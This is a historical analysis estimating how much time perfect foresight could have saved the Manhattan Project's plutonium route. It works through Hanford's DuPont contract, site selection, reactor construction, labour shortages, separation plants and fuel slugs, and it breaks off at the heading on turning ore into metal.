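# How much perfect foresight could have shortened the Manhattan Project

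## What the question asks, and how long the project took

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, and private firms designed and built most of its factories. Its first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945 in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. The next two exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

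When Groves took over in September 1942, nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor. Plutonium, the metal that two of those three bombs would use, existed in pure form only as a microscopic sample that the chemist Glenn Seaborg had produced the month before. Engineers had to design plutonium factories without a working reactor or enough of the metal to handle.

The question is how much sooner the bomb could have been ready if a planner had had perfect foresight in September 1942. Perfect foresight here means knowing in advance the result of every experiment, calculation and engineering trial the project would have run. The planner would still have had only the factories, workers and materials of that year, and no extra authority.

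The Manhattan Project took 1,027 days, or about 34 months, from the day Groves took charge to the Trinity test. People spent some of those days finding things out. They spent others pouring concrete or waiting while uranium sat in a reactor, which foresight would not have sped up. Estimating how much time foresight could have saved is hard mostly because it is difficult to separate these two kinds of day.

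The question is also useful outside the history of the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the project as a reference case for people developing other technologies that could reshape the world, including artificial intelligence. A very capable AI might give a large construction project some of the advantage of perfect foresight, so it is worth knowing how many months a planner with every answer on the first day would still need.

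### Two materials for a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split other atoms. Few materials can sustain this chain reaction fast enough for a bomb, and the project pursued two of them, enriched uranium and plutonium.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular mass) that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Chemistry cannot separate the two, because they behave identically in chemical reactions. Separation has to rely on their difference in mass, which is a little over one per cent. Popp, de Klerk and Reed explain in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026) that any enrichment method therefore has to repeat its work over many consecutive steps. The project did this in enormous plants at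 Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium exposed to radioactivity eventually decays into plutonium, according to the Department of Energy's *Production Reactor (Pile) Design*. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. A reactor built for this purpose is a production reactor, which the project called a pile. Each of the three at Hanford, in Washington State, was a 1,200-ton stack of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it, according to the Department of Energy's *100 Area*. The tubes held 200 tons of uranium in slugs, short cylinders sealed in aluminium, and pumps pushed 30,000 gallons of river water past them every minute to carry off the heat. Each reactor was designed to run at 250 megawatts of heat, and "full power" below means that figure.

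Popp and colleagues estimate that a reactor of this kind makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt. At full power, each reactor would make a little under 190 grams a day, and the three Hanford reactors could produce enough for a bomb roughly every eleven days. Accumulating the plutonium was therefore quick compared with getting everything running.

There is also a delay between when a reactor starts making plutonium and when the plutonium is available, because each batch has to go through three stages in order. A slug first stays in the reactor for an irradiation period while plutonium builds up inside it. It comes out dangerously radioactive, so operators store it for a cooling period until the most intense radioactivity has decayed. Then it goes to a separation plant, where a crew working by remote control from behind thick concrete extracts the plutonium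 chemically.

Popp and colleagues put the cost to the end of 1945 at about $390 million for Hanford and about $1.2 billion for Oak Ridge. Ord remarks that the plutonium and uranium routes finished their first bombs within three days of each other. That is true of the bombs dropped on Japan, but counting the Trinity test, plutonium was first by three weeks. A planner who wants one bomb as soon as possible needs only one route, and plutonium was both cheaper and earlier. The main estimate therefore follows plutonium, and the report covers enriched uranium separately later.

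### Critical path and float

Ord lays out the prerequisites of the bomb as a diagram of "ands" and "ors". A bomb needs the basic ideas, political commitment and a development programme. The development programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and plutonium needs a reactor, a way to separate the product and a workable bomb design. He points out that the diagram leaves out the order in which these things have to happen. An estimate of time needs that order and a duration for every task.

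In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest finishing date. Float is the amount of time a task can slip or be sped up without changing that date.

Take an example with three tasks and invented round numbers. Building a reactor takes 12 months. Making its fuel takes 8 months, and the two jobs can go on side by side. Running the reactor takes another 3 months and cannot begin until both are done. The total is the longer of the first two tasks plus the third:

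max(12, 8) + 3 = 15 months

The reactor and the run form the critical path. The fuel has 4 months of float.

If foresight cuts the fuel job from 8 months to 2, because the planner already knows the right method, it removes six months of research, but the project still finishes in month 15. If foresight instead cuts the reactor from 12 months to 6, the fuel becomes the longer job at 8 months and the project finishes in month 11. Saving 6 months on the reactor therefore saves only 4 on the project. With both cuts, the project finishes in month 9. The run takes 3 months in every case because it depends on physics, which the planner's knowledge can't change.

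Adding up all the research that turned out to be unnecessary therefore doesn't give the time that foresight could have saved. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released days after the bombings, Smyth judged that a large percentage of the results of investigations between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never be used, or at least not as intended. He explained that the project designed and built the plutonium plant while the research was still under way, so researchers pursued alternatives and checked unlikely causes of failure during construction. Such work costs money and wears people out, but it delays the project only when somebody on the critical path has to wait for it.

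The project had also gambled, which saved some of the time that foresight would otherwise have saved. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw Groves, decided to skip the pilot-plant stage for plutonium and for two methods of enriching uranium, and to go straight from research to industrial scale. A pilot reactor was built at Oak Ridge from February 1943, but work at Hanford went ahead without waiting for its results. The pilot reactor was designed to produce 1 megawatt, and the Hanford reactors 250 each. Smyth thought that nobody in his right mind would consider scaling up this much in a single stage in peacetime. Perfect foresight would therefore have saved the Manhattan Project less time than it would have saved a careful peacetime project, which would have waited for its pilot plant.

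### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the chronology in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The last column counts days from 23 September 1942.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1942 | Groves, newly promoted to brigadier general, takes charge | 0 |
| 2 December 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | 70 |
| 16 January 1943 | Groves approves the Hanford site | 115 |
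| 4 October 1943 | DuPont, the contractor for Hanford, releases the reactor design drawings | 376 |
| 26 September 1944 | B Reactor, the first of the three at Hanford, starts up | 734 |
| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, receives its first plutonium | 863 |
| 4 February 1945 | B Reactor reaches full power | 865 |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test of a plutonium bomb | 1,027 |
| 6 August 1945 | Hiroshima (enriched uranium) | 1,048 |
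| 9 August 1945 | Nagasaki (plutonium) | 1,051 |

Some of these dates differ slightly between accounts, but not by enough to matter to an estimate in months. The Army named Groves head of the project on 17 September and promoted him six days later. The chronology dates B Reactor's start to 27 September 1944, while the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* gives 10:48 p.m. on the 26th.

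The two February entries are in the correct order. Los Alamos had its first plutonium two days before B Reactor reached full power, because the first slugs processed in the separation plant came from the reactor while it was still running below full power. The reactor had shut down within a day of starting because xenon, a fission product, absorbed its neutrons, and it then took months to reach full power.

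The table divides the 1,027 days into four stretches:

- 376 days until DuPont released the reactor drawings
- 358 days from the drawings to the start-up of B Reactor
- 129 days from start-up to the first plutonium at Los Alamos
- 164 days from that delivery to Trinity

The longest stretch, more than a third of the total, ended when the builders got drawings of the reactor in October 1943. Foresight could most obviously have helped here. But during those months Groves also signed up DuPont and chose a site, the Army began buying the land, and work started on a construction camp. A planner who already had the reactor design would still have had to do all of this.

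Work had also begun before Day 0. According to the Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb*, the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's research centre in Chicago, started designing a full-scale production reactor in June 1942. The reactor drawings therefore took about sixteen months from first sketches to release, and a little over twelve of those months came after Day 0.

### When did construction of B Reactor begin?

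Sources give different start dates for B Reactor's construction, and therefore different build times. *Hanford B Reactor*, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), has construction starting on 7 June 1943. The Department of Energy's chronology puts the groundbreaking on 27 August. The landmark history gives October, and describes the reactor as ready for fuel "just 11 months later".

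The dates in these accounts differ because they refer to different work. According to the Department of Energy's account of the reactor area, crews could not start on the reactor itself until DuPont released the drawings, but the engineers already knew that it would produce 250 megawatts and could calculate from that how much cooling water it needed. So crews started on the waterworks on 27 August. DuPont's engineers drove the first stakes for the reactor building on 10 October, six days after the drawings came out. The June date must refer to some kind of preparatory work on the site, since nobody had reactor drawings then.

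The start-up on 26 September 1944 came 477 days after the June date, 396 days after the August date and 352 days after the October date. The August interval is almost exactly thirteen months, which is probably the source of the "thirteen months" in the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*.

A spread of four months is large when the question is how many months could have been saved. October is the right start date for the reactor building, but the 352 days from then understate the time needed to build a production reactor on bare ground. By October the crews had already begun work on the water supply, and they had the support of a camp and a supply organisation that had been growing since spring. The construction volume of the Army's official history, compiled by the Manhattan District (1946), dates the start of construction at Hanford as a whole to 18 March 1943.

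### Three kinds of planner

The main measure is the time from 23 September 1942 until the first plutonium weapon is ready. The historical endpoint is the Trinity test, though a planner who knew that the bomb worked might not have needed a test. A variant starts on 1 January 1942.

"Knowing the answers" can mean quite different things, and the estimate changes a good deal depending on which is meant.

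In the answers-only case, the planner knows what works and can tell DuPont, for example, which process to use and which worries to ignore, but contractors must still produce the drawings, specifications and orders. In the blueprint case, complete drawings, specifications and parts lists for the historical plants exist on the first day. In the free-choice case, the planner may also choose plants that the industry of 1942 could have built but that engineers designed only later, such as centrifuge plants for enriching uranium.

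The gap between the first two cases is wide because drafting was a large job that lasted nearly as long as construction. According to the design volume of the official history, also from the Manhattan District (1946), the designers first had a statement of what the plant must do on 1 February 1943 and completed the final drawings in March 1945. Construction ended on 31 March. Crews often worked from handwritten notes and sketches, according to the Hanford Site, because the draughtsmen were still drawing the reactor while it was being built. Perfect knowledge of physics would have spared the draughtsmen many revisions, but they would still have had to produce the drawings.

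### What foresight does not supply

Foresight is knowledge. A fast project also needs authority, money, labour and materials, and the planner gets no more of these than Groves had.

Authority is the easiest to overlook, because people in a thought experiment do what the planner tells them. The early American programme shows how little knowledge can achieve without it. British scientists worked out the essentials of a uranium bomb before the Americans did and sent their findings to the United States in the MAUD report. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, who then headed the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and nothing happened until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Ord counts about $15 million of American spending in the three years before major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Popp and colleagues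 think a well-organised and well-funded programme could have done the roughly three years of basic research before mid-1942 much faster. A good part of the early delay, then, came from people not acting on what was already known or easily knowable. This is the main reason to start the clock with Groves, who had the power to act.

Money was a smaller obstacle after September 1942. When landowners around Hanford took the Army to court over the price of their land, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who was in charge of the site, settled with them to save time. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that time was more important than money. The project was already spending money to save days wherever it could, so a planner with a bigger budget might not have saved much more time.

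Labour and materials were both short. According to ASCE, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307 to build Hanford, where the workforce peaked at about 45,000. The Manhattan District records that the supply of labour never met the demand. It also lists roughly 47,000 purchase orders by DuPont and another 7,200 by the government. Buyers ordered the slowest items, such as stainless steel, as soon as the design was advanced enough to specify them. With foresight, the design would have been ready sooner and the orders placed earlier, but the steelworks would still have needed time to make the steel, and other war plants would still have been competing for it.

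A planner could move resources within the project. Popp and colleagues estimate that the uranium bomb consumed two-thirds of the project's money and manpower. Groves had to back both uranium and plutonium because he could not know which would work. A planner who knew that plutonium would work could have sent some of the uranium bomb's workers and steel to Hanford without asking the country for more. The time saved would depend on whether Hanford was short of what Oak Ridge was using, and on how easily it could be transferred, since workers are easier to move than a half-built factory.

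### Why the choice of clock matters

Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a planner with foresight needs 700 days from the first order to a finished plutonium weapon.

On the main clock, the planner starts on 23 September 1942 and finishes on 23 August 1944. That is 327 days before Trinity, a saving of 32 per cent on the historical 1,027 days. On the variant clock, the same plan starts on 1 January 1942 and finishes on 2 December 1943, 592 days before Trinity. Counted from that earlier start, the historical project took 1,292 days, so the saving is 46 per cent.

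The extra 265 days in the second version come entirely from starting earlier, since the planner is no cleverer and the plants go up no faster. On 1 January 1942 the United States had been at war for less than a month, and the Army did not set up the Manhattan Engineer District until 13 August. Starting in January therefore gives the planner nearly nine months of authority that nobody in the real project had, and the time this saves should not be counted as a gain from foresight.

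## Designing and building the Hanford plants

On 13 September 1944 Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor in Chicago, pushed the first slug of uranium into B Reactor. It was Day 721, counting from the day Groves took charge. The table divides those days into periods by what was happening and gives each a rough label.

| Period | Days | What happened | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
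| 23 September to 21 December 1942 | 89 | Groves recruits DuPont | Waiting for knowledge |
| 21 December 1942 to 16 January 1943 | 26 | The Army and DuPont choose a site | Waiting for knowledge |
| 16 January to 18 March 1943 | 61 | The Army takes over the first land | Waiting for land |
| 18 March to 27 August 1943 | 162 | Crews build the camp, roads and services | Building, while DuPont designs |
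| 27 August to 4 October 1943 | 38 | Crews start the waterworks without reactor drawings | Waiting for knowledge |
| 4 October 1943 to 1 February 1944 | 120 | Reactor foundations | Building, and waiting for people |
| 1 February to 19 May 1944 | 108 | Reactor base and shield | Building |
| 19 May to 11 June 1944 | 23 | Graphite | Building |
| 11 June to 13 September 1944 | 94 | Top shield, piping and wiring | Building |

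According to the labels, the project spent 153 of the 721 days waiting for knowledge, but this is only a first estimate. The 162 days in the middle include some waiting that is not labeled as such, because DuPont was still designing the reactor while crews built the camp. Foresight also wouldn't have eliminated the 89 days before DuPont signed, because a planner with all the answers would still have needed a company to do the work.

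### Recruiting DuPont

Groves briefed two senior DuPont men on 31 October 1942, Day 38. They protested that the company knew nothing about physics and that the project seemed beyond human capability. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), by the government and DuPont, describes what followed. DuPont staff spent three days in Chicago in November and found serious difficulties but nothing obviously fatal, provided that the remaining experiments went well. The company then suggested comparing plutonium with the rival methods, and a committee of five, three of them DuPont employees, spent six days doing so. DuPont signed on 21 December and began organising its staff in January.

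The two reviews took nine of the 51 days between briefing and signature. Most of the rest presumably went on meetings, reports and DuPont's deliberations. The company had reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to physics, since according to Smyth it had already taken on all the war work its organisation could be expected to handle.

Complete drawings of a working reactor would have settled whether it could work, but engineers would still have been scarce. The planner could, however, have approached DuPont in the first week instead of the sixth. If the company had still taken 51 days to sign, it would have done so around Day 58, a month earlier than it did.

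### Helium or water

The choice of coolant shapes most of a reactor's design. In November 1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory preferred helium. DuPont's engineers agreed and ranked ordinary water fourth, according to the Atomic Archive.

Water absorbs neutrons, which makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. The reaction keeps going only if k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, is at least 1. Cooling with water would lower k by about 3 per cent, and because nobody had yet run a reactor, nobody could be certain that the design had that much to spare. Eugene Wigner, who led the theoretical physicists in Chicago, trusted his calculations and had written two reports on water cooling by July 1942.

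Fermi's first reactor settled the matter on 2 December by showing that k was higher than expected. Meanwhile, helium looked worse the longer DuPont studied it. Smyth mentions the danger of radioactive gas leaking under pressure, the difficulty of getting large blowers quickly, and the trouble of loading and unloading the uranium. Wigner's group delivered a fuller report on 9 January 1943, and DuPont dropped helium in February.

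Because DuPont signed only on 21 December, its designers can have spent at most six to ten weeks on the wrong coolant. The Chicago engineers lost more time, since they had spent part of 1942 drawing up a helium plant. In September, a planner with foresight would have set them to work on the water-cooled design in Wigner's July report, and DuPont would have had a fairly detailed version of it when it signed. Knowing the coolant in advance would probably have saved two or three months of design work.

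That still leaves the 245 days from 1 February 1943, when the designers got their requirements, to the release of the reactor drawings on 4 October. One cause of the delay was the reactors' high power. Uranium was scarce, so DuPont could build only a few reactors and had to run each at high power. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the 250-megawatt rating made the design "slow and difficult".

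The other cause was the number of things that nobody knew. In September 1943, weeks before the drawings came out, DuPont and the government still doubted whether graphite would stand up to intense radiation. They feared that cooling water might eat through the thin aluminium around the slugs, or that the by-products of fission might poison the chain reaction. They calculated that the failure of as few as 15 badly placed tubes could put a reactor out of action, and radioactivity would make repairs close to impossible. So the designers had to allow for a long list of failures, most of which never happened. Foresight would have shortened that list a great deal. (The poisoning did happen, and it belongs to the story of the start-up.)

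A planner might also have picked a smaller reactor. Smyth notes that if the reactors had been smaller, the first could have been built faster, but they would have used uranium and graphite less efficiently. On the figures given earlier, one reactor at full power makes enough plutonium for a bomb in about 33 days, and a 100-megawatt reactor would need about 82. The smaller design would therefore have had to save seven weeks of construction to produce a bomb's worth of plutonium by the same date.

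### The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge

Even a planner who knew the answers probably could not have saved time by skipping the pilot reactor. DuPont took on the pilot plant on 8 January 1943, broke ground for the reactor on 27 April, and had it running on 4 November, a month after the Hanford reactor drawings were issued.

The pilot reactor and the Hanford reactors would both have been gas-cooled, but the Hanford design changed from helium to water. The project kept the pilot air-cooled because that was the quickest way to get a few grams of plutonium for experiments. Smyth writes that it then ceased to be a pilot plant except for chemical separation. Its main contribution to the Hanford reactors was the layout. According to the Atomic Archive, the Chicago designers had planned a vertical arrangement with water tanks, but gave it up after seeing DuPont's horizontal channels for the pilot.

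The pilot's separation plant was more useful. Experience at Oak Ridge helped reduce the number of separation plants DuPont planned for Hanford from eight to four. Hanford's operators also trained there. Skipping the pilot would have freed some DuPont engineers while the company was designing the big reactors, but the crews would have arrived at Hanford with no practice in handling radioactive slugs.

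DuPont needed at most 109 days to get from contract to excavation on the pilot reactor, and it had to finish the reactor's design before digging. The pilot was far simpler than B Reactor, so 109 days is a generous lower limit on how long DuPont would have needed to draw up B Reactor's design, even with every design question already answered.

### Site, land and camp

The project first planned to build the production reactors at Oak Ridge. Late in 1942 Groves rejected that site because a reactor that released radioactive material could endanger people nearby and the enrichment plants. A new site needed at least 25,000 gallons of clean water a minute, about 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, and no town of more than a thousand people within 20 miles of the dangerous area.

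Matthias and two DuPont engineers toured candidate sites in four western states in the second half of December. On 1 January Matthias telephoned Groves to say that Hanford beat the others in almost every respect. It had the Columbia River, gravel for concrete, firm ground, and a high-voltage line already crossing it.

Groves approved the site on 16 January. The Secretary of War authorised the purchase of land on 8 February, a judge granted possession on 23 February, and the Army acquired its first tract on 10 March. Payment was slow, and by 18 June the government had sent out only nineteen cheques for some two thousand completed sales. Disputes with landowners over money didn't delay construction, because the Army could take possession before settling them. Groves even let farmers stay to harvest their crops, because he didn't need their fields immediately.

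A planner who knew on the first day that Hanford would be the site would have skipped the search and started the paperwork. In 1943, the Army acquired the first tract 53 days after approval. At that pace, it could have had land by mid-November 1942.

The estimates below keep the reactors at Hanford, though a planner with perfect foresight might have built them at Oak Ridge, where the Army had already acquired land for the whole programme. That planner would have known that the wartime reactors would run without the disaster Groves feared. The project ruled out Tennessee power for the reactors because the enrichment plants there would use up the surplus, but a planner who wanted only plutonium wouldn't have built those plants. However, DuPont's president disliked having reactors 20 miles from Knoxville, and the planner has no authority to overrule him. Smyth also calls the Columbia the country's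 finest supply of pure cold river water, which is important for a water-cooled reactor.

The builders needed housing before they could build anything else. Matthias and DuPont's construction manager sketched the layout of the whole works on 2 March 1943. To save time, they put the camp on the site of Hanford village, which already had a railway branch, roads, wells and an electricity substation. The first arrivals slept in 125 Army tents and began putting up barracks on 6 April. Workers finished the last of 195 barracks on 27 May 1944. The barracks and prefabricated huts could hold 39,050 people, and another 12,000 lived in trailers.

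The planners had expected to need 25,000 to 28,000 workers and to house half of them in the camp. They couldn't have made a much better estimate in March 1943, because nobody knew what the reactors or separation plants would look like. DuPont had sensibly designed the camp so that it could grow. With foresight it could have ordered the right number of beds from the beginning, and crews wouldn't have been building barracks in the spring of 1944, when carpenters and electricians were badly needed at the reactors.

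### From drawings to first fuel

Crews got from the reactor drawings to the first slug in 345 days. They spent them as follows:

- 120 days digging the foundations and pouring a concrete floor 28 feet thick
- 108 days setting the cast-iron base and building up the shield around the sides
- 23 days stacking the graphite
- 94 days on the top shield, the piping, the wiring and everything else

Most of the work on the shield involved heavy parts that had to be placed precisely. The shield had an inner layer of cast-iron blocks and an outer layer of steel and pressed wood, and its front and rear walls contained 726 sections weighing ten tons each. Workers had to level the base to within a few thousandths of an inch because more than two thousand tubes would later have to line up with holes at both ends.

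The graphite went in quickly by comparison. A shop on the site finished the blocks on an assembly line, and men in special uniforms and gloves laid them layer by layer, vacuuming as they went.

For the last stretch of construction, the Atomic Archive gives about a month after mid-May for the graphite and top shield, then two more for piping and wiring. That work would have ended around mid-August, four weeks before Fermi arrived with his slug. Crews may have spent those weeks testing. They may also have been waiting for fuel, since the canning shop had only just built up enough good slugs by September (see the account of the fuel).

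It seems that foresight could not have cut the 345 days by much. The Manhattan District lists six kinds of difficulty in constructing the reactor buildings: labour, materials, massive construction, close tolerances, tests and construction techniques. Perfect foresight could have helped with the techniques and made some of the tests unnecessary, but the concrete structures would have been just as massive. If the drawings had been ready earlier, workshops could have made more of the shield while the concrete was being poured, which might have saved a few weeks. The larger possible saving is in the 120 days spent on foundations, but that depended on labour.

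### Not enough people

The construction workforce peaked at 45,096 on 21 June 1944, and DuPont hired more than twice that number over the whole job. Departing workers told interviewers that they disliked the isolation and the conditions. They also said that nobody had given them a reason to think their work mattered to the war, a complaint that secrecy made hard to answer.

The Manhattan District blamed the early turnover and absenteeism on the site's incomplete facilities, and judged that both seriously threatened to delay the job. In November 1943, while workers were laying the foundations of B Reactor, 9.8 per cent of the workforce was absent. By September 1944 the figure had fallen to 5.3 per cent.

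DuPont tried most of the ways an employer can get more work done. It paid labourers about $8 a day when $3 or $4 was usual, and skilled pipefitters and electricians $15 when $10 was normal. People worked ten-hour days, at first five and a half days a week and later six. Unions let members of some trades work outside their classification so that urgent jobs could go ahead. Time lost to strikes and stoppages was only about 0.01 per cent of the hours worked from December 1943 onwards.

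Welders and pipefitters were especially scarce. Welders had to show fifteen years of work records and then pass a test that four in five applicants failed, because nobody would be able to reach the joints once the reactor had run. The Army would fly in pipefitters from any union branch that could spare twenty, and in August 1944 it also released 198 from its own ranks. The first of these soldiers reached Hanford on 1 September, less than two weeks before B Reactor was first loaded with fuel, so they can have done little to help build it.

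Hanford had the War Production Board's highest procurement rating, AAA, which gave it top priority for raw materials and supplies. The rating didn't provide welders or guarantee prompt delivery, even of steel. Buyers split orders for similar items among several suppliers to speed up procurement.

The best evidence of how many more workers a faster schedule required is a chart from January 1944. Nichols (1944), the Army colonel who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, sent it to Groves on 21 January, drawing on a meeting with DuPont two days earlier. It showed the workforce needed to finish the three reactor units at different intervals. Finishing them two months apart would take 48,000 people, and three months apart would take 42,000. The least demanding option on the chart called for 38,000. Hanford had 31,500 at the time.

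Nichols gave two reasons why those estimates had risen considerably. Hanford had missed its early labour targets and now needed extra people to catch up, and more complete plans had shown that there was more to build. So a shortage of workers had already put Hanford behind schedule in January 1944, at the end of the 120 days of foundation work. Part of those 120 days was spent waiting for people, though we can't tell from these figures whether it was two weeks or two months.

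Nichols recommended the two-month intervals. Operators began loading D Reactor 83 days after B and F Reactor 72 days after D, and the workforce peaked at about 45,000. Both the intervals and the workforce fall between the two-month and three-month rows of his chart, which suggests that DuPont's estimates were good. Going from three-month to two-month intervals would have required about 6,000 more workers and brought the last reactor forward by two months.

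For a planner who wants one bomb quickly, the later reactors matter much less than the first. Nichols's chart also showed expected deliveries of plutonium, apparently in bomb-sized units. Over the period it covered, the fastest schedule yielded only one more unit than the slower ones. A planner who knew this could have left F Reactor until last or dropped it, and moved its workers to B Reactor and the separation plant. Groves and his scientific adviser James Conant considered cancelling F Reactor in July 1944, when it was less than a quarter complete. They kept it because they didn't trust their estimates of how much plutonium a bomb would need.

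### Starting with the drawings in hand

Even if the planner had the complete reactor drawings on 23 September 1942, they would still need the contract, the land and the camp before building the reactors.

Work on the site could sensibly begin once DuPont had signed and the Army had land. If DuPont were approached in the first week, it could sign on Day 58, and land would be available at about the same time. If the company still took until 21 December to sign, work could begin on Day 89.

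The historical record gives two markers for how long the camp, roads and power supply took before crews could work on a reactor area. Work on the waterworks for B Reactor began 162 days after the start of construction on 18 March 1943. But *Hanford B Reactor Building Hazard Assessment Report* (Griffin and Sharpe, 1999) gives the same 7 June start as ASCE, and if that was preparatory work at the reactor, some crews could work there after only 81 days.

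The answers-only planner has the same wait and also needs DuPont to draw the reactor. The estimated time for the drawings, counted from when the company signs, ranges from 109 days, as for the pilot reactor, to the 245 days DuPont actually took. Construction of the reactor can begin when both the site and the drawings are ready.

| | Quick assumptions | Slow assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont signed and land available | Day 58 | Day 89 |
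| Site ready for reactor work | Day 139 | Day 251 |
| Drawings ready, answers-only case | Day 167 | Day 334 |
| Reactor work starts, blueprint case | Day 139 | Day 251 |
| Reactor work starts, answers-only case | Day 167 | Day 334 |
| Reactor work started historically | Day 382 | Day 382 |

In the blueprint case, construction of the reactor begins 131 to 243 days earlier than it actually did. In the answers-only case, it begins 48 to 215 days earlier.

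The labour record makes the slow end look more believable. Hanford took ten months from the start of construction to reach 31,500 workers, and it was short of workers throughout. Crews starting on a reactor 81 days after the first truck arrived would have been small and living in tents in winter. They could have done the excavation, but they probably couldn't have kept to the 120-day pace for the foundations, which was itself slow because of the labour shortage.

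Hiring workers in the war economy would have been no easier a year earlier. Most of Hanford's operators came from DuPont's explosives plants, which cut back or stopped production only during 1943. Hiring them in 1942 would have taken them from plants that still needed them.

In the slow column, finished drawings are also worth little once the site becomes the bottleneck. The site is ready on Day 251, 162 days after DuPont signs. An answers-only planner does just as well as one with finished blueprints if the contractor can draw the reactor in 162 days instead of 245. That one-third cut seems achievable when nobody has to argue about coolants or allow for failures that won't happen.

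Each reactor also needed a water plant, which OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific and technical information, compares to that of a large city, with a river pump house, settling basins and filters. Crews had up to 383 days to build the one at B Reactor, from August 1943 to the loading of the first fuel. If they needed all of that time, the water plant took longer to build than the reactor and would add about five weeks to the schedules above.

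Starting earlier would also have created a cooling problem. DuPont left refrigeration out of B Reactor's cooling system to save time, because the reactor would first run in winter, when the river was cold. Starting 131 days earlier would have meant loading fuel around 5 May 1944 and running into the summer, when the Columbia was too warm. The planner would have had to build the refrigeration plant or run the reactor at lower power until autumn.

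### Why the separation plants came last

Crews broke ground for the western separation area on 26 June 1943, and the work there was 3 per cent complete by the end of the year. According to the Atomic Archive, DuPont stopped work on the separation areas that summer because it had too few workers and no formal blueprints, and moved its people to B Reactor. Crews had dug only two enormous holes in the separation areas by the end of 1943.

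The blueprints were missing partly because nobody yet knew which chemical process would extract the plutonium. Smyth records that the process was still undecided in January 1943, and that the Metallurgical Laboratory gave itself until 1 June to choose one. The chemists had only about half a milligram of plutonium to practise on. In late 1942 they had agreed on the general shape of the building, a row of thick-walled concrete compartments, but the pipes and tanks inside depended on the process. A planner with foresight could have named the process on the first day and given the draughtsmen eight more months.

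Labour was the other main constraint, and foresight would have eased it less. DuPont didn't have enough skilled workers to build everything at once, so it gave priority to the fuel shops and reactors, which it would need first. Serious work on the separation plants began in January 1944. Late design changes and late deliveries of stainless steel pipe and a crane then delayed T Plant, the first separation plant to operate. Crews finished it in December 1944, and it took in its first slugs on the 26th.

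That was 91 days after B Reactor started up. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* had allowed for three months of irradiation at full power and then two months of cooling, so T Plant was about two months early by the original plan. In practice the operators used slugs with less irradiation and cooling, so the plant was ready only just in time.

If B Reactor had started up 131 days sooner and nothing else had changed, its slugs would have sat in storage pools until the separation plant, T Plant, opened on the same December day as it actually did. This would have wasted most of the four-month head start, but not all of it, because the slugs in the pools would have contained more plutonium by then and T Plant would have had a larger stock to process.

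To keep the gain, the planner also has to bring forward T Plant, which took about 360 days of serious work. T Plant would be needed about 449 days after the first stakes for the reactor building: 345 until the reactor was loaded, 13 to start it up, and 91 for irradiation and cooling at the historical pace. Crews could therefore begin T Plant about 89 days after the reactor without delaying the plutonium.

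Both jobs need pipefitters and welders at the same time, and DuPont had tried to run them together in 1943 and gave up. The planner, however, would know how little of the plan was necessary. DuPont built three separation plants. T Plant did all the separation until the second plant opened on 13 April 1945, and the third, U Plant, processed no slugs during the war and served as a training facility. The planner could have moved the U Plant crews to T Plant in the first months of 1944, or earlier if the drawings existed, without needing any extra workers.

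## Making the uranium, graphite and fuel

On the quickest schedule above, B Reactor would have been ready for its first fuel on 14 January 1944, eight months early, but it would have stood empty for lack of usable fuel. According to *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), DuPont's history of its own fuel work, only about a quarter of the slugs that Hanford was sealing in late April 1944 were acceptable. DuPont thought it could have enough for one reactor by 1 July, but only if it lowered its standards. Building the reactor faster, with no other change, would therefore have brought the first loading forward by at most about 74 days, from 13 September to 1 July.

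Sealing was the last step in a long chain that began with uranium ore. Foresight would have helped a great deal with some steps and hardly at all with others.

### How much metal a reactor needed

The first reactor, in Chicago, contained about 6 tons of uranium metal. Its builders used uranium oxide for the rest of the fuel because they had no more metal. For the Oak Ridge pilot reactor, DuPont planned to seal about 100 tons of uranium slugs, considerably more than the reactor needed to start up. A Hanford reactor needed at least 200 tons of metal, over thirty times as much as the first reactor had.

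DuPont planned on about 50,000 slugs for B Reactor. Each was about 8 inches long and weighed roughly 8 pounds, which gives the 200 tons mentioned earlier. But that was apparently enough to fill only about 1,500 of the 2,004 tubes. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff 2004), by an engineer who worked on the reactor's design and start-up, gives 1,500 as the calculated minimum for a chain reaction. A planner who knew about the xenon would want every tube full, which would take about 67,000 slugs, or 270 tons, with the same number of slugs per tube.

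Making the slugs also required much more metal than they contained. Suppliers delivered the uranium as cast billets, a press squeezed the billets into rods, and machinists cut the rods into slugs. In August 1943 only about 62.5 per cent of a billet's weight ended up in finished slugs. At that yield, 50,000 slugs would require about 320 tons of billets, and 67,000 slugs about 430 tons. Suppliers could recast the solid scrap, so not all of this had to be new uranium.

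### From ore to metal

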